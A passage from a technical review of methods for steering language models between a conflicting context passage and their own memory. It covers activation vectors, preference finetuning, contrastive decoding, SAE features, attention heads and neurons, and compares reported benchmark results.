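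Steered in this way, the finetuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%. The same direction gave 73% in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had not been trained on the task. That model did much worse with written instructions. In the base model, which has had no instruction training, pair accuracy was 0%. But when the prompt also contained ten worked examples, steering the base model worked better than steering the finetuned one. The direction must therefore have existed before the finetuning, although it was much less effective in a finetuned version of the base model.

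Minder and colleagues also measured the distance along *u* between activations under the two instructions. Across versions of Llama, this distance had a correlation of 0.91 with pair accuracy. The same procedure produced working directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, but the values of *c* do not transfer between models. Gemma needed 150 to answer from the passage and −100 to answer from memory.

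Steering towards the passage worked best when the model could copy the answer. In an arithmetic test, the models did better when the passage gave a false result for the whole expression, such as (5 + 1)/2 = 7, than when it gave a false result for only part of it, such as 5 + 1 = 8, and the models had to work out the rest.

### How ContextFocus builds its vector

*ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary difference in means, which needs neither the finetuned model nor the trained direction that Minder and colleagues needed. It uses two prompts for each of 1,501 examples from NQ-Swap. One contains the passage, the question and an instruction to answer from the context, and the other contains only the question. In one example, the question is who played Mike Stivic in the sitcom *All in the Family*, and the passage has been altered to name Mirai Nagasu instead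 of Rob Reiner. The instruction has 20 different wordings, so that the vector depends less on any one of them.

With *s* for the instruction, *c* for the passage and *q* for the question, the vector is the average over all examples of

*h*(*s*, *c*, *q*) − *h*(*q*),

where *h* is the activation at the last token of the prompt. During generation, the method adds α*v* to the activation at each token after the prompt.

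The two groups of prompts also differ in length and in whether they contain a document, and Anand and colleagues do not sort the examples by the model's answer. The vector therefore contrasts prompts that have a passage and an instruction with prompts that have neither, rather than cases where the model follows a passage with cases where it ignores one. The steering tests are needed to show whether the vector makes the model follow passages.

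To choose the layer, they steered at each layer in turn with α = 2 on 200 held-out NQ-Swap questions. Steering worked best at layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 in Mistral-7B and layer 32 in Llama-3.1-70B. Layer 13 is close to the layers that Minder and colleagues identified in the same 8B model, but no one has compared the two directions.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) also reports a change in this part of the model. The researchers measured the activation direction from false to true answers with and without a passage in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike near layer 15. Passages that contradicted the model's memory rotated the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

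Anand and colleagues then tested which parts of the prompt the vector depends on. The table gives rates, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Swap. The last row shows a version of contrastive activation addition built from two-choice questions in which one option follows the passage and the other follows memory.

| Vector | What it contrasts | Context-following rate | Memory rate |
|---|---|---|---|
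| None | – | 55.5 | 22.8 |
| Passage only | *h*(*c*, *q*) − *h*(*q*) | 67.0 | 11.4 |
| Instruction only | *h*(*s*, *c*, *q*) − *h*(*c*, *q*) | 64.0 | 18.1 |
| Combined (ContextFocus) | *h*(*s*, *c*, *q*) − *h*(*q*) | 75.4 | 8.0 |
| Two-choice questions | passage's option − memory's option | 69.5 | 12.1 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that the passage and the instruction work best when the vector contrasts them jointly. A simpler reading is that the two effects add. The combined vector is the sum of the passage vector and the instruction vector, because *h*(*c*, *q*) cancels when they are added. The passage vector raises context-following by 11.5 points and the instruction vector by 8.5, a total of 20.0, and the combined vector raises it by 19.9. The combined vector is probably also longer than either part, so it steers more strongly at the same α. Anand and colleagues do not report results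 with all three vectors at the same length, or with random vectors.

The source of the examples mattered more than their number. A vector built from 1,500 of ConFiQA's training questions was almost the same as one built from 13,500, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. These vectors raised context-following on ConFiQA's QA subset to only about 55%, whereas the NQ-Swap vector raised it to 71%. Oddly, examples from the benchmark itself worked less well, and the paper does not explain why. The choice of layer may have contributed, since the researchers selected it with NQ-Swap vectors.

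### Choosing the strength

The next table shows Anand and colleagues' results from steering Llama-3.1-8B at different strengths on 1,000 questions. The paper attributes these figures to NQ-Swap in one place and to ConFiQA's QA subset in another, but the unsteered rate fits ConFiQA. An output counts as looping if back-to-back repeats of short phrases make up more than a small part of it. The "neither" column is calculated from the two before it.

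| α | Context-following | Memory | Neither | Memorisation ratio | Looping outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1% | 30.4% | 33.5% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 17.7% | 22.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 7.5% | 21.7% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 5.9% | 36.8% | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 5.0% | 70.7% | 17.1% | 52.9% |

The best setting is α = 2, which has the highest context-following rate and almost no looping. Choosing the setting with the lowest memory rate or memorisation ratio would have given a worse result. The memory rate keeps falling up to α = 4, where the model gives neither answer 71% of the time. The memorisation ratio is lowest at α = 3 because it excludes replies with neither answer, which increase sharply between α = 2 and α = 3.

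Looping also starts too late to serve as the only warning. At α = 3, only 4.2% of outputs loop, but context-following has already fallen by 13.5 points. Some replies stop too soon instead. Given a passage naming Brian Niccol as chief executive of Starbucks, the model answered "Brian Niccol" at α = 1 and α = 2, but "Brian Nic" at α = 3.

A researcher choosing a strength should therefore look for the peak in context-following on held-out questions and check the generated text for repetition and truncation. Testing half steps would also help, because context-following rose 10.5 points between strengths 1 and 2 and fell 13.5 points between 2 and 3, so the best value could lie on either side of 2. Anand and colleagues used α = 2 for all three models and every question, after a separate sweep on 737 NQ-Swap questions also peaked there. They note that some questions would benefit from stronger steering.

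### Prompting, finetuning and contrastive decoding

In these tests, the ordinary prompt already instructs the model to answer according to the context. Putting the passage in quotation marks after "Bob said" and asking the question "in Bob's opinion" makes a large difference. The model can then truthfully report what Bob said, so it no longer has to state something false as a fact.

The table gives context-following rates in percent on ConFiQA, from samples of 1,500 questions per subset.

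| Model and subset | Ordinary prompt | Steering | Bob prompt | Steering and Bob prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, QA | 35.3 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MR | 30.2 | 54.5 | 36.9 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MC | 12.5 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 48.6 |
| Mistral-7B, QA | 58.9 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 75.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MR | 29.3 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 51.4 |
| Mistral-7B, MC | 19.7 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, QA | 47.3 | 65.9 | 64.0 | 74.7 |
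| Llama-3.1-70B, MR | 37.1 | 47.3 | 52.1 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MC | 28.8 | 40.9 | 50.6 | 53.4 |

On simple questions, steering and the Bob prompt are about equally good at getting the model to answer from the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raises the rate of passage answers from 35.3% to 70.9%, and the prompt raises it to 70.4%. That difference is too small to matter with 1,500 questions. Steering leaves fewer memory answers than the prompt (9.3% against 15.4%) but produces more replies with neither answer.

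On multi-hop questions, steering is far better than the Bob prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, but the prompt is slightly better in Mistral and clearly better in the 70-billion-parameter model. When the 70-billion-parameter model is already given the Bob prompt, steering adds 10.7 points on QA but less than 3 on either multi-hop subset.

Combining steering with the Bob prompt helps everywhere except on Llama-3.1-8B's multi-hop questions, where adding the prompt to steering lowers the rate by about 5 points. Replies with neither answer increase from 29% to 36% on MR and from 36% to 41% on MC, while the memory rate hardly changes. The same thing happened in the sweep when α was too high. A lower α might suit the combination better, but Anand and colleagues do not report a sweep with the Bob prompt.

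The Bob prompt is also unreliable across models. When Bi and colleagues tested a prompt of this type on the QA subset, it raised context-following from 24.0% to 58.0% in Qwen2-7B but lowered it from 35.8% to 32.7% in Llama-3-8B.

Finetuning can also increase context-following. Bi and colleagues' method, Context-DPO, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt *x*: a faithful answer *y*<sub>f</sub>, which reasons from the altered passage, and a stubborn answer *y*<sub>s</sub>, which reasons from the true facts. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises the average of

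−log σ( β log [π(*y*<sub>f</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>f</sub> | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*<sub>s</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>s</sub> | *x*)] ).

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability under the original model, and β controls how far the two may differ. The loss falls as the faithful answer becomes more likely relative to the stubborn one. The stubborn answers are essential. When Bi and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B on the faithful answers alone, context-following on QA rose only from 61.5% to 63.2%, while Context-DPO raised it to 92.3%.

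A third approach, contrastive decoding, leaves both the weights and the activations alone. It runs the model with and without the passage and favours the next tokens that the passage makes more likely. COIECD is a version that first tries to detect a conflict, so that it intervenes only when necessary. Anand and colleagues reran both methods on their own models, with these context-following rates in percent:

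| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: QA | MR | MC | Mistral-7B: QA | MR | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIECD | 35.5 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 62.1 | 32.9 | 25.9 |
| COIECD and Bob prompt | 69.7 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 71.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Context-DPO | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 | 72.9 | 42.2 | 32.9 |
| Context-DPO and Bob prompt | 81.1 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 77.4 | 57.3 | 56.9 |

Context-DPO with the Bob prompt has the highest rate on every subset in both models. Steering is competitive with Context-DPO only under the ordinary prompt, where its rate is higher on QA and MC in Llama and on MC in Mistral. COIECD alone does little for Llama.

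Steering takes less time to set up. On an A100 data-centre graphics processor, computing the vector from 1,501 examples took about 13 minutes, while training Context-DPO on 13,500 examples took about five and a half hours. The finetuned model then runs at normal speed and doesn't require access to its activations. Finetuning also affects prompts that contain no passage, so Bi and colleagues used TruthfulQA to check for damage. Scores changed by about a point or less in most cases, and the largest drops were about 2 points, in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. With steering, an application can set α to zero when there is no passage.

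Decoding times need some care. The figures are averages over the three subsets under Anand and colleagues' tests.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens | Llama-3.1-8B: seconds | Mistral-7B: tokens | Mistral-7B: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.2 | 1.91 | 27.1 | 1.16 |
| COIECD | 36.1 | 5.00 | 27.8 | 4.25 |
| Context-DPO | 28.1 | 1.80 | 33.1 | 2.07 |
| ContextFocus | 15.6 | 1.25 | 24.9 | 1.18 |

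COIECD is slow because it needs three passes through the model. ContextFocus cuts Llama's total response time by a third, but only because the replies are half as long; time per token rises from about 0.06 to 0.08 seconds. In Mistral, where replies get only slightly shorter, the total time does not fall.

### What the score rewards

The examples in the ContextFocus paper suggest that Llama's replies became shorter because the steered model stopped correcting the passage. One passage credits the score of the 1997 film *Titanic* to John Williams. Without steering, the model replied that James Horner performed it, not John Williams as mentioned in the context. With steering, it wrote that John Williams composed the score. Another passage states that Batman originated from France and that the official language of France is Irish. The unsteered model replied that the language is French, while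 the steered model wrote, "The official language of France is Irish."

In both cases, the scoring rule counts the steered reply as a success although it is false, and the unsteered reply as a failure although it is true and warns the user about an error in the document. A reply that gave the passage's answer but noted that it appears to be wrong would probably serve most users best, but it would also fail, because the rule excludes replies that reject the passage's answer. The rise from 35.3% to 70.9% therefore includes an unknown number of cases in which steering removed a correct warning.

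The same change improves the answer when the passage is right and the model's memory is out of date. In the Starbucks example, the unsteered model's answer still named Kevin Johnson as chief executive and Brian Niccol as the head of the restaurant chain Chipotle. Niccol had moved to Starbucks after the model's training data ended. As this is the same kind of case as the Bristol example, the steered answer is both faithful to the passage and correct.

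NQ-Swap and ConFiQA cannot distinguish between these two situations, because every conflict in them comes from an inserted falsehood. A model that followed passages only when they were plausible would score badly on both. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with ones of the wrong type, such as a person's name where a date belonged, and noted that a model "may have good reason to doubt" such a passage. On questions like those in its training data, their model kept to the original answer at least 83% of the time when a name or place replaced a number or date. This would ordinarily count as over-reliance on memory, but here it also protects against planted misinformation.

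Every passage in the two benchmarks contains an answer to the question, so the scores don't measure whether steering makes a model copy from a distractor passage. In one encouraging example from the ContextFocus paper, the passage described the first Harry Potter book and the question was about a prophecy in the fifth. Without steering, the model wrote a long answer from memory, but with steering at α = 1, it replied that the passage did not mention the prophecy.

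How strongly to steer depends on how far the documents can be trusted. A company answering questions from its own current price list has reason to steer towards the passage. Someone checking a newspaper's claims may want to steer towards the model's memory, which Minder and colleagues' direction allows and Anand and colleagues did not test.

### Removed functions in code

Trivia questions have short answers that a model can copy. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested a case where the model must instead use the new information to write a program. Programming libraries change after a model's training ends, so the code it remembers may no longer run. The researchers imitated this with invented changes to Python. Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters first solved a programming problem. The researchers then gave each model the same problem again, adding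 a statement that Python had removed a function or operator the model had just used, or had replaced the function with a new one that worked identically.

The models mostly ignored the statement. The largest model used the removed function again in 83% of its programs and the removed operator in 89%. When the prompt named a replacement function, 52% of its programs still used only the old one, 14% used both, and 26% used only the new one. The share of programs that were correct and followed the prompt was 14% with or without a named replacement.

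Larger models followed the prompt more often on this task, but less often on questions about capital cities. The 1-billion-parameter model avoided the removed function in 5% of its programs, compared with 17% for the largest model. When the prompt gave a false capital, the smallest model repeated it 48% of the time and the largest less than 1% of the time.

To steer the models, Bae and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for prompts with and without a conflicting statement, and kept only the part along a probe's direction. In the largest model, steering led 10.5% of the programs that had not obeyed the prompt to obey it on one set of problems, and 5.7% on the other. Even these figures may be too high, because a program counts as obeying a removal if it no longer contains the function, whether or not it runs.

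The researchers also trained a probe on trivia questions and applied it to code. It reached 81% accuracy at one layer of the largest model but was close to chance at most other layers. A steering vector based on the trivia probes switched 9.2% of that model's programs, about as many as vectors based on code did.

These results are much weaker than those of ContextFocus, but the two experiments differ in steering strength as well as task. Bae and colleagues added their vector only at its original length, which may have been too small. On ConFiQA, Llama-3.1-8B did best with its vector at twice the original length.

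## Editing features, attention heads and neurons

Adding a vector to the residual stream affects every later part of the model that reads from it. Some researchers have tried to change less by finding, and then editing only, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, attention heads or individual neurons that determine whether the model outputs "Bristol" or "Leeds". Their methods differ mainly in how they search for these parts.

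### SpARE: adding and removing SAE features

*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpARE, a three-step method that uses the same kind of SAE features other researchers have used to detect known entities.

The researchers first collect activations by running the model on questions whose passages contradict its memory. They sort the questions by whether the model answers from the passage or from memory. Every prompt contains a conflicting passage, unlike in ContextFocus, where only one of the two groups has a document. For each question, the SAE converts the activation at the prompt's last token into feature strengths.

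The second step scores every feature *j* by the mutual information between its strength *Z*<sub>*j*</sub> and the source of the answer, *Y*:

*I*(*Z*<sub>*j*</sub>; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*z*, *y*) log [*P*(*z*, *y*) / (*P*(*z*) *P*(*y*))].

The score is zero if the feature's strength gives no information about which source the model will use. SpARE keeps the highest-scoring features and labels each one a context feature or a memory feature, depending on which group it is stronger in on average.

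The third step edits the activation. To steer towards the passage, SpARE computes

*h*′ = *h* + α [Σ<sub>context</sub> max(*c*<sub>*j*</sub> − *a*<sub>*j*</sub>, 0) *d*<sub>*j*</sub> − Σ<sub>memory</sub> min(*a*<sub>*j*</sub>, *m*<sub>*j*</sub>) *d*<sub>*j*</sub>],

where *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the feature's current strength, *d*<sub>*j*</sub> is its direction, and *c*<sub>*j*</sub> and *m*<sub>*j*</sub> are its average strengths in the passage group and the memory group. Suppose a context feature has a strength of 1 and its usual strength is 4. SpARE adds 3 units of it. If its strength is already 5, SpARE adds nothing. A memory feature with a strength of 3 and a usual strength of 2 loses 2 units. Steering towards memory swaps the two roles.

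SpARE makes this edit only at the last token of the prompt, in layers 13 to 16 of Llama-3-8B and in six layers between 23 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma, it uses fewer than 0.05% of the features in those layers. The table gives the percentage of NQ-Swap questions that each method made the model answer from the intended source.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: passage | Llama-3-8B: memory | Gemma-2-9B: passage | Gemma-2-9B: memory |
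|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.7 | 26.6 | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| Activation addition (one vector) | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.9 | 27.7 |
| Contrastive decoding | 65.7 | 33.7 | 63.1 | 41.2 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 73.4 | 43.7 | 70.2 | 43.1 |
| SpARE | 77.7 | 47.5 | 73.8 | 44.1 |

SpARE did far better than the single vector but only one to four points better than three worked examples in the prompt. The examples were less dependable on Macnoise, a second set of conflicting passages. Llama answered from the passage 69.4% of the time with neither method, 51.8% with the examples and 92.2% with SpARE.

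In this experiment, SpARE had to both add and remove features. When Zhao and colleagues only removed the unwanted features, the model gave neither answer, and when they only added the wanted ones, it did worse than with no steering.

### Key paths: fewer features, chosen by their effects

Mutual information measures correlation, so a high score does not show that a feature influences the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (September 2026) by strengthening SpARE's context features one at a time in Gemma-2-9B. Most had little effect, but in layers 30 and 31 a few worked better alone than SpARE did with the whole set. In layer 30, the most effective feature had a fairly low mutual information score.

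Their method, key path identification, still starts from mutual information but then tests what each feature does:

1. It takes the ten highest-scoring context features in each of many layers.
2. It strengthens each feature separately on ten questions. In the same layer and in each later one, it records the five features whose strength rises most. Each of these gets an incoming link from the feature that raised it.
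3. It ranks features by their number of incoming links, on the theory that a feature many others activate is where their effects converge.
4. It steers with the top-ranked features one at a time on 200 questions. The layer of the most effective one becomes the key layer.
5. It steers with the top-ranked features in the key layer and the layers before it, and ignores later layers.

This leaves 8 to 15 features in total, whereas SpARE can use more than 50 in one layer. The method only adds features. Zhao and colleagues had found that adding features without removing any failed, but they added a larger set and stopped at each feature's usual strength, whereas Zhang and colleagues add a multiple of each feature's largest observed strength.

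The table gives the percentage of questions on which each method switched the model's answer to the one in the passage. The rates without steering are close to zero because the test used only questions that the models had answered from memory despite a conflicting passage. The last two columns give accuracy on separate questions where the passage agrees with the model's memory. Without steering, that accuracy was at least 99%.

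| Dataset and model | Switched by SpARE | Switched by key paths | No conflict: SpARE | No conflict: key paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B | 68.8 | 72.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| NQ-Swap, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 50.7 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| NQ-Swap, Gemma-2-9B | 69.5 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| Macnoise, Llama-3-8B | 55.7 | 63.8 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| Macnoise, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 58.5 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
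| Macnoise, Gemma-2-9B | 43.0 | 75.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

The average gain is 10 points, but more than half comes from Gemma on Macnoise, where Zhang and colleagues think SpARE used the wrong layers. The average gain in the other five rows is under 6 points. The reduction in damage is more consistent. With SpARE, Gemma wrongly answered 23% of the NQ-Swap questions that had no conflict, compared with less than 1% with key paths.

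The difference was larger on FaithEval, which has longer invented passages. With settings from NQ-Swap, SpARE cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 48.0% to 13.1%, while key paths raised it to 60.9%. However, key paths with the NQ-Swap settings lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K's math problems from 38.2% to 33.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that strengthening an effective feature in Gemma made most attention heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the passage. Other methods change those heads directly.

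### PH3: removing attention heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues proposed in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) that some attention heads ("memory heads") retrieve the answer from memory and others ("context heads") copy it from the context. Their method, PH3, finds both kinds and switches off the ones that favour the unwanted source.

To score a head, PH3 uses prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" It runs the model on this prompt and then on a copy with "Rome" replaced by a placeholder, saving the output of every head both times. It then runs the original prompt again with every head fixed at its original output, except for the one under test, which gets its output from the placeholder run. The head's context score is

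*S* = average of [*P*(Rome) − *P*(Paris)]<sub>original</sub> − [*P*(Rome) − *P*(Paris)]<sub>head replaced</sub>.

A positive score means the head made the passage's answer more likely, and a negative score means it made that answer less likely. Holding the other heads' outputs fixed keeps changes in those heads from affecting the score. To steer towards the passage, PH3 sets the outputs of the heads with the most negative scores to zero. To steer towards memory, it does the same to heads chosen by a similar score for memory answers.

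Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, PH3 could raise the average share of memory answers about capital cities from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. In LLaMA2-7B, an instruction to use the context worked almost as well as PH3, giving 96.6% context answers against 97.4%. But when a full document replaced the single sentence of context, the instruction gave only 2.2% and PH3 gave 73.4%. Jin and colleagues did not test how removing heads affected the models' other abilities.

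Later evidence has been less favourable. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested PH3 in both directions and five other techniques, including prompting and finetuning, on relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages. Most struggled to handle all three kinds of passage, and many did better on simple artificial datasets than on realistic ones. PH3's main results come from artificial sentences about capitals.

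### JuICE: heads that serve both sources

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can depend on the prompt. They removed heads from Gemma-2B and measured the effect on capital-city questions when the prompt contained either a single false sentence or a paragraph of persuasive false evidence. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer in the single-sentence case. In the paragraph case, removing two of those four decreased that probability. One head's effect went from +0.13 with the single sentence to −0.17 with the paragraph.

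Removing too many heads can also reduce the benefit. With the false paragraph, the probability of the correct answer was 0.03 with no heads removed, 0.12 with the best head removed, 0.24 with the best three removed, and 0.14 with the best ten removed.

Suppose an early head marks "Bristol" in the press release and a later head copies whatever is marked. If a researcher wants "Leeds" and removes the early head, the later head has nothing to copy and may retrieve "Leeds" from memory. Removing the later head too, because it was originally a context head, would then remove the answer the researcher wanted. Li, Chen and Tong prove that this can happen in a simplified two-layer model.

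Their method, JuICE (short for "just run twice"), addresses both problems. It first multiplies each head's output by different factors on four example questions, and keeps only heads whose effect is never harmful in any type of conflict. It usually selects about five. It then runs the model once without changes and saves the outputs *o*<sub>*h*</sub> of those heads. In a second run, it adds a multiple of each saved output to the head's new output:

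*o*<sub>*h*</sub>″ = *o*<sub>*h*</sub>′ + *s* *o*<sub>*h*</sub>,

with *s* positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. The correction therefore reflects what each head did before any other head changed.

The table shows how often each method gave the true answer, in percent, averaged over six sets of facts. The one-run version is JuICE without the saved outputs.

| Method | Gemma-2B: no conflict | False sentence | False paragraph | Llama-2-7B: no conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
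|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Prompt | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| One-run version | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

JuICE's advantage is largest with persuasive paragraphs. It also avoids the harm PH3 does to Gemma when there is no conflict. The heads JuICE selected using questions about capitals also worked for questions about athletes, authors and companies.

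Steering towards the passage gave a smaller advantage. On NQ-Swap, JuICE raised Llama-3-8B's rate from 18.5% to 35.3%, but contrastive decoding reached 34.7% and a prompt 33.4%. Most of JuICE's lead here came from tasks such as completing a well-known proverb with an unusual ending.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) compared JuICE with activation patching, a search similar to PH3's, on conflicts between facts in a model's own memory. The two worked about equally well on facts about invented people, but JuICE did better on real-world conflicts and needed fewer heads in some models.

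### Focus directions: changing where heads look

PH3 and JuICE change what a head contributes to the residual stream. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead change which parts of the prompt a head attends to. They aim to reduce distraction by irrelevant passages, not conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory.

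Researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. For each attention head, they measured how much attention went to that document while the model wrote its answer. Only 37 of the 672 heads gave it more than 10% of their attention on average. The top head gave the document 29% when the model answered correctly and 11% when it answered wrongly.

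When the researchers told the model's top 20 heads which document was relevant, by increasing their attention to it directly, accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. This is an upper limit, since a real application would not know which document to favour. They therefore trained two vectors for each head to increase its attention to relevant documents in general. A head compares a query vector *q* from the current position with a key vector *k* from each earlier position. Steering changes the comparison to

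(*q* + α*d*<sub>*Q*</sub>) · (*k* + α*d*<sub>*K*</sub>) / √*F*,

where *F* is the length of the vectors, and a softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention. In this formula, adding *d*<sub>*K*</sub> raises the scores of all positions by the same amount, which the softmax ignores. The term α*d*<sub>*Q*</sub> · *k* therefore does the selecting, by favouring keys that point along *d*<sub>*Q*</sub>. The key vector can matter in practice if the model adds position information after the change.

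At α = 0.3 in the top 20 heads, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%, about a quarter of the gain from knowing the right document. At α = 1, it fell to 45.8%. The extra attention came mostly from the start of the prompt, where heads tend to put spare attention. Attention to the irrelevant documents did not fall.

The directions helped less on HELMET, a broader benchmark with long prompts. On its question-answering tasks with retrieved documents and 32,000 tokens of context, positive steering raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 57.7 to at most 58.8 and lowered the Llama model's score from 63.0 to 62.1 or less. Zhu and colleagues report that positive or negative steering improved scores in 34 of 48 task categories. But they tried four settings in each category. If all four differed from the baseline only by chance, the best would still beat it in about 38 of the 48.

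### IRCAN: reweighting neurons

Each neuron *i* in an MLP layer writes a fixed vector *v*<sub>*i*</sub> to the residual stream, scaled by a strength *a*<sub>*i*</sub> that depends on the input, so the layer's output is Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub>. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) use this structure in *IRCAN* (identifying and reweighting context-aware neurons), a method designed to identify and strengthen the neurons that contribute most to processing the context.

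Reweighting multiplies a selected neuron's contribution by a factor β, which changes *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub> to β*a*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub>. A neuron that is inactive on a prompt still contributes nothing, so the change depends on the input, unlike the addition of a fixed vector. However, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and reweighting changes its contribution to all of them. SAEs are an attempt to separate these unrelated things. Neither Hagström and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included IRCAN in their comparisons.

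### Do SAE features steer well?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on the use of SAEs for steering. The benchmark tests methods of steering a model to write about a given concept, and scores the text on how well it incorporates the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the user's instruction. Steering with SAE features did worse than steering with a difference in means, and far worse than prompting.

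Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the problem was the choice of features. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to certain words, from output features, which make the model write certain words. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much the probability of the best-ranked listed token rises, adjusted for its rank.

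Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma-2, input scores are highest in the early layers and output scores are highest in the last third. One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an output score close to zero. Strengthening it did nothing at first and then made the model repeat "school". Strengthening a feature in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 produced a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair.

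The table gives AxBench scores (higher is better) for Gemma-2-9B-it at two layers. Arad and colleagues measured the scores in the last two rows and took the others from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, AxBench's run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
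| SAE, new run, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement over AxBench as nearly threefold, but part of it appeared before they filtered any features. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 in AxBench to 0.387 in their unfiltered run, and filtering added only 0.083. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent language-model judge may explain the first increase. Filtering added more at layer 20, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546.

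The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because filtering discards every concept whose feature has a low output score, while the other methods' averages include all the concepts. The results are good evidence that the output score identifies features that steer well, but they do not show that SAEs match trained vectors on the same concepts. Prompting still scores about twice as high as the best SAE result.

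Neither side tested knowledge conflicts. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the general point about selection, since the features that best predicted the source of an answer were often not the ones that changed it. However, the output score may not suit this task, because it is designed to find features that promote particular words, and a feature for following the passage would have to promote "Bristol" in one prompt and "Komšić" in another.

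### Choosing what to edit

Feature methods are hard to justify for this purpose alone unless a ready-made SAE is available. Zhao and colleagues needed about 300 hours on an A100 graphics processor to train an SAE for one layer of Llama-2-7B, while a ContextFocus vector takes minutes. Key path identification needs SAEs for many consecutive layers, and Zhang and colleagues found no suitable set for models with 70 billion parameters or more. Smaller Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models have public SAEs, so they don't require this training. The remaining search, which maps the links between features, took 3.9 hours on one A100 for Gemma-2-9B.

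Methods that edit attention heads don't need an SAE. PH3 used 200 examples to find its heads, and JuICE used four, plus a validation set to choose the scaling factors. PH3 adds no computation when the model answers, and because it sets whole heads to zero, a developer could build the change into the weights. JuICE has to run the model a second time, but it is the better choice when the misleading text may be long and persuasive, such as a web page written to deceive the model.

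When most passages agree with the model's memory, damage to ordinary answers matters more than how often steering succeeds when the two conflict. Among the feature methods, key paths have the best evidence on this damage. A researcher using heads or neurons would have to run the same check by steering the model on questions with no conflict and counting the answers that become wrong.

An edit to eight features or five heads is easier to inspect than a vector with thousands of numbers. A researcher can look up the text that activates each feature, or see which words a head attends to. But Zhang and colleagues note that the text that activates a feature rarely explains a general behaviour like following a passage. The layer 8 feature for "primary" had a clear description but almost no useful effect. A researcher can learn more by changing one feature or head at a time and seeing which answers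 change.

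## Testing whether the model itself uses the direction

Even if a direction predicts whether a model will answer "Bristol" or "Leeds", and adding it changes "Leeds" to "Bristol", the unedited model may choose between the press release and its memory in some other way. Testing whether it uses the direction requires a different experiment.

### Reading, steering and reliance

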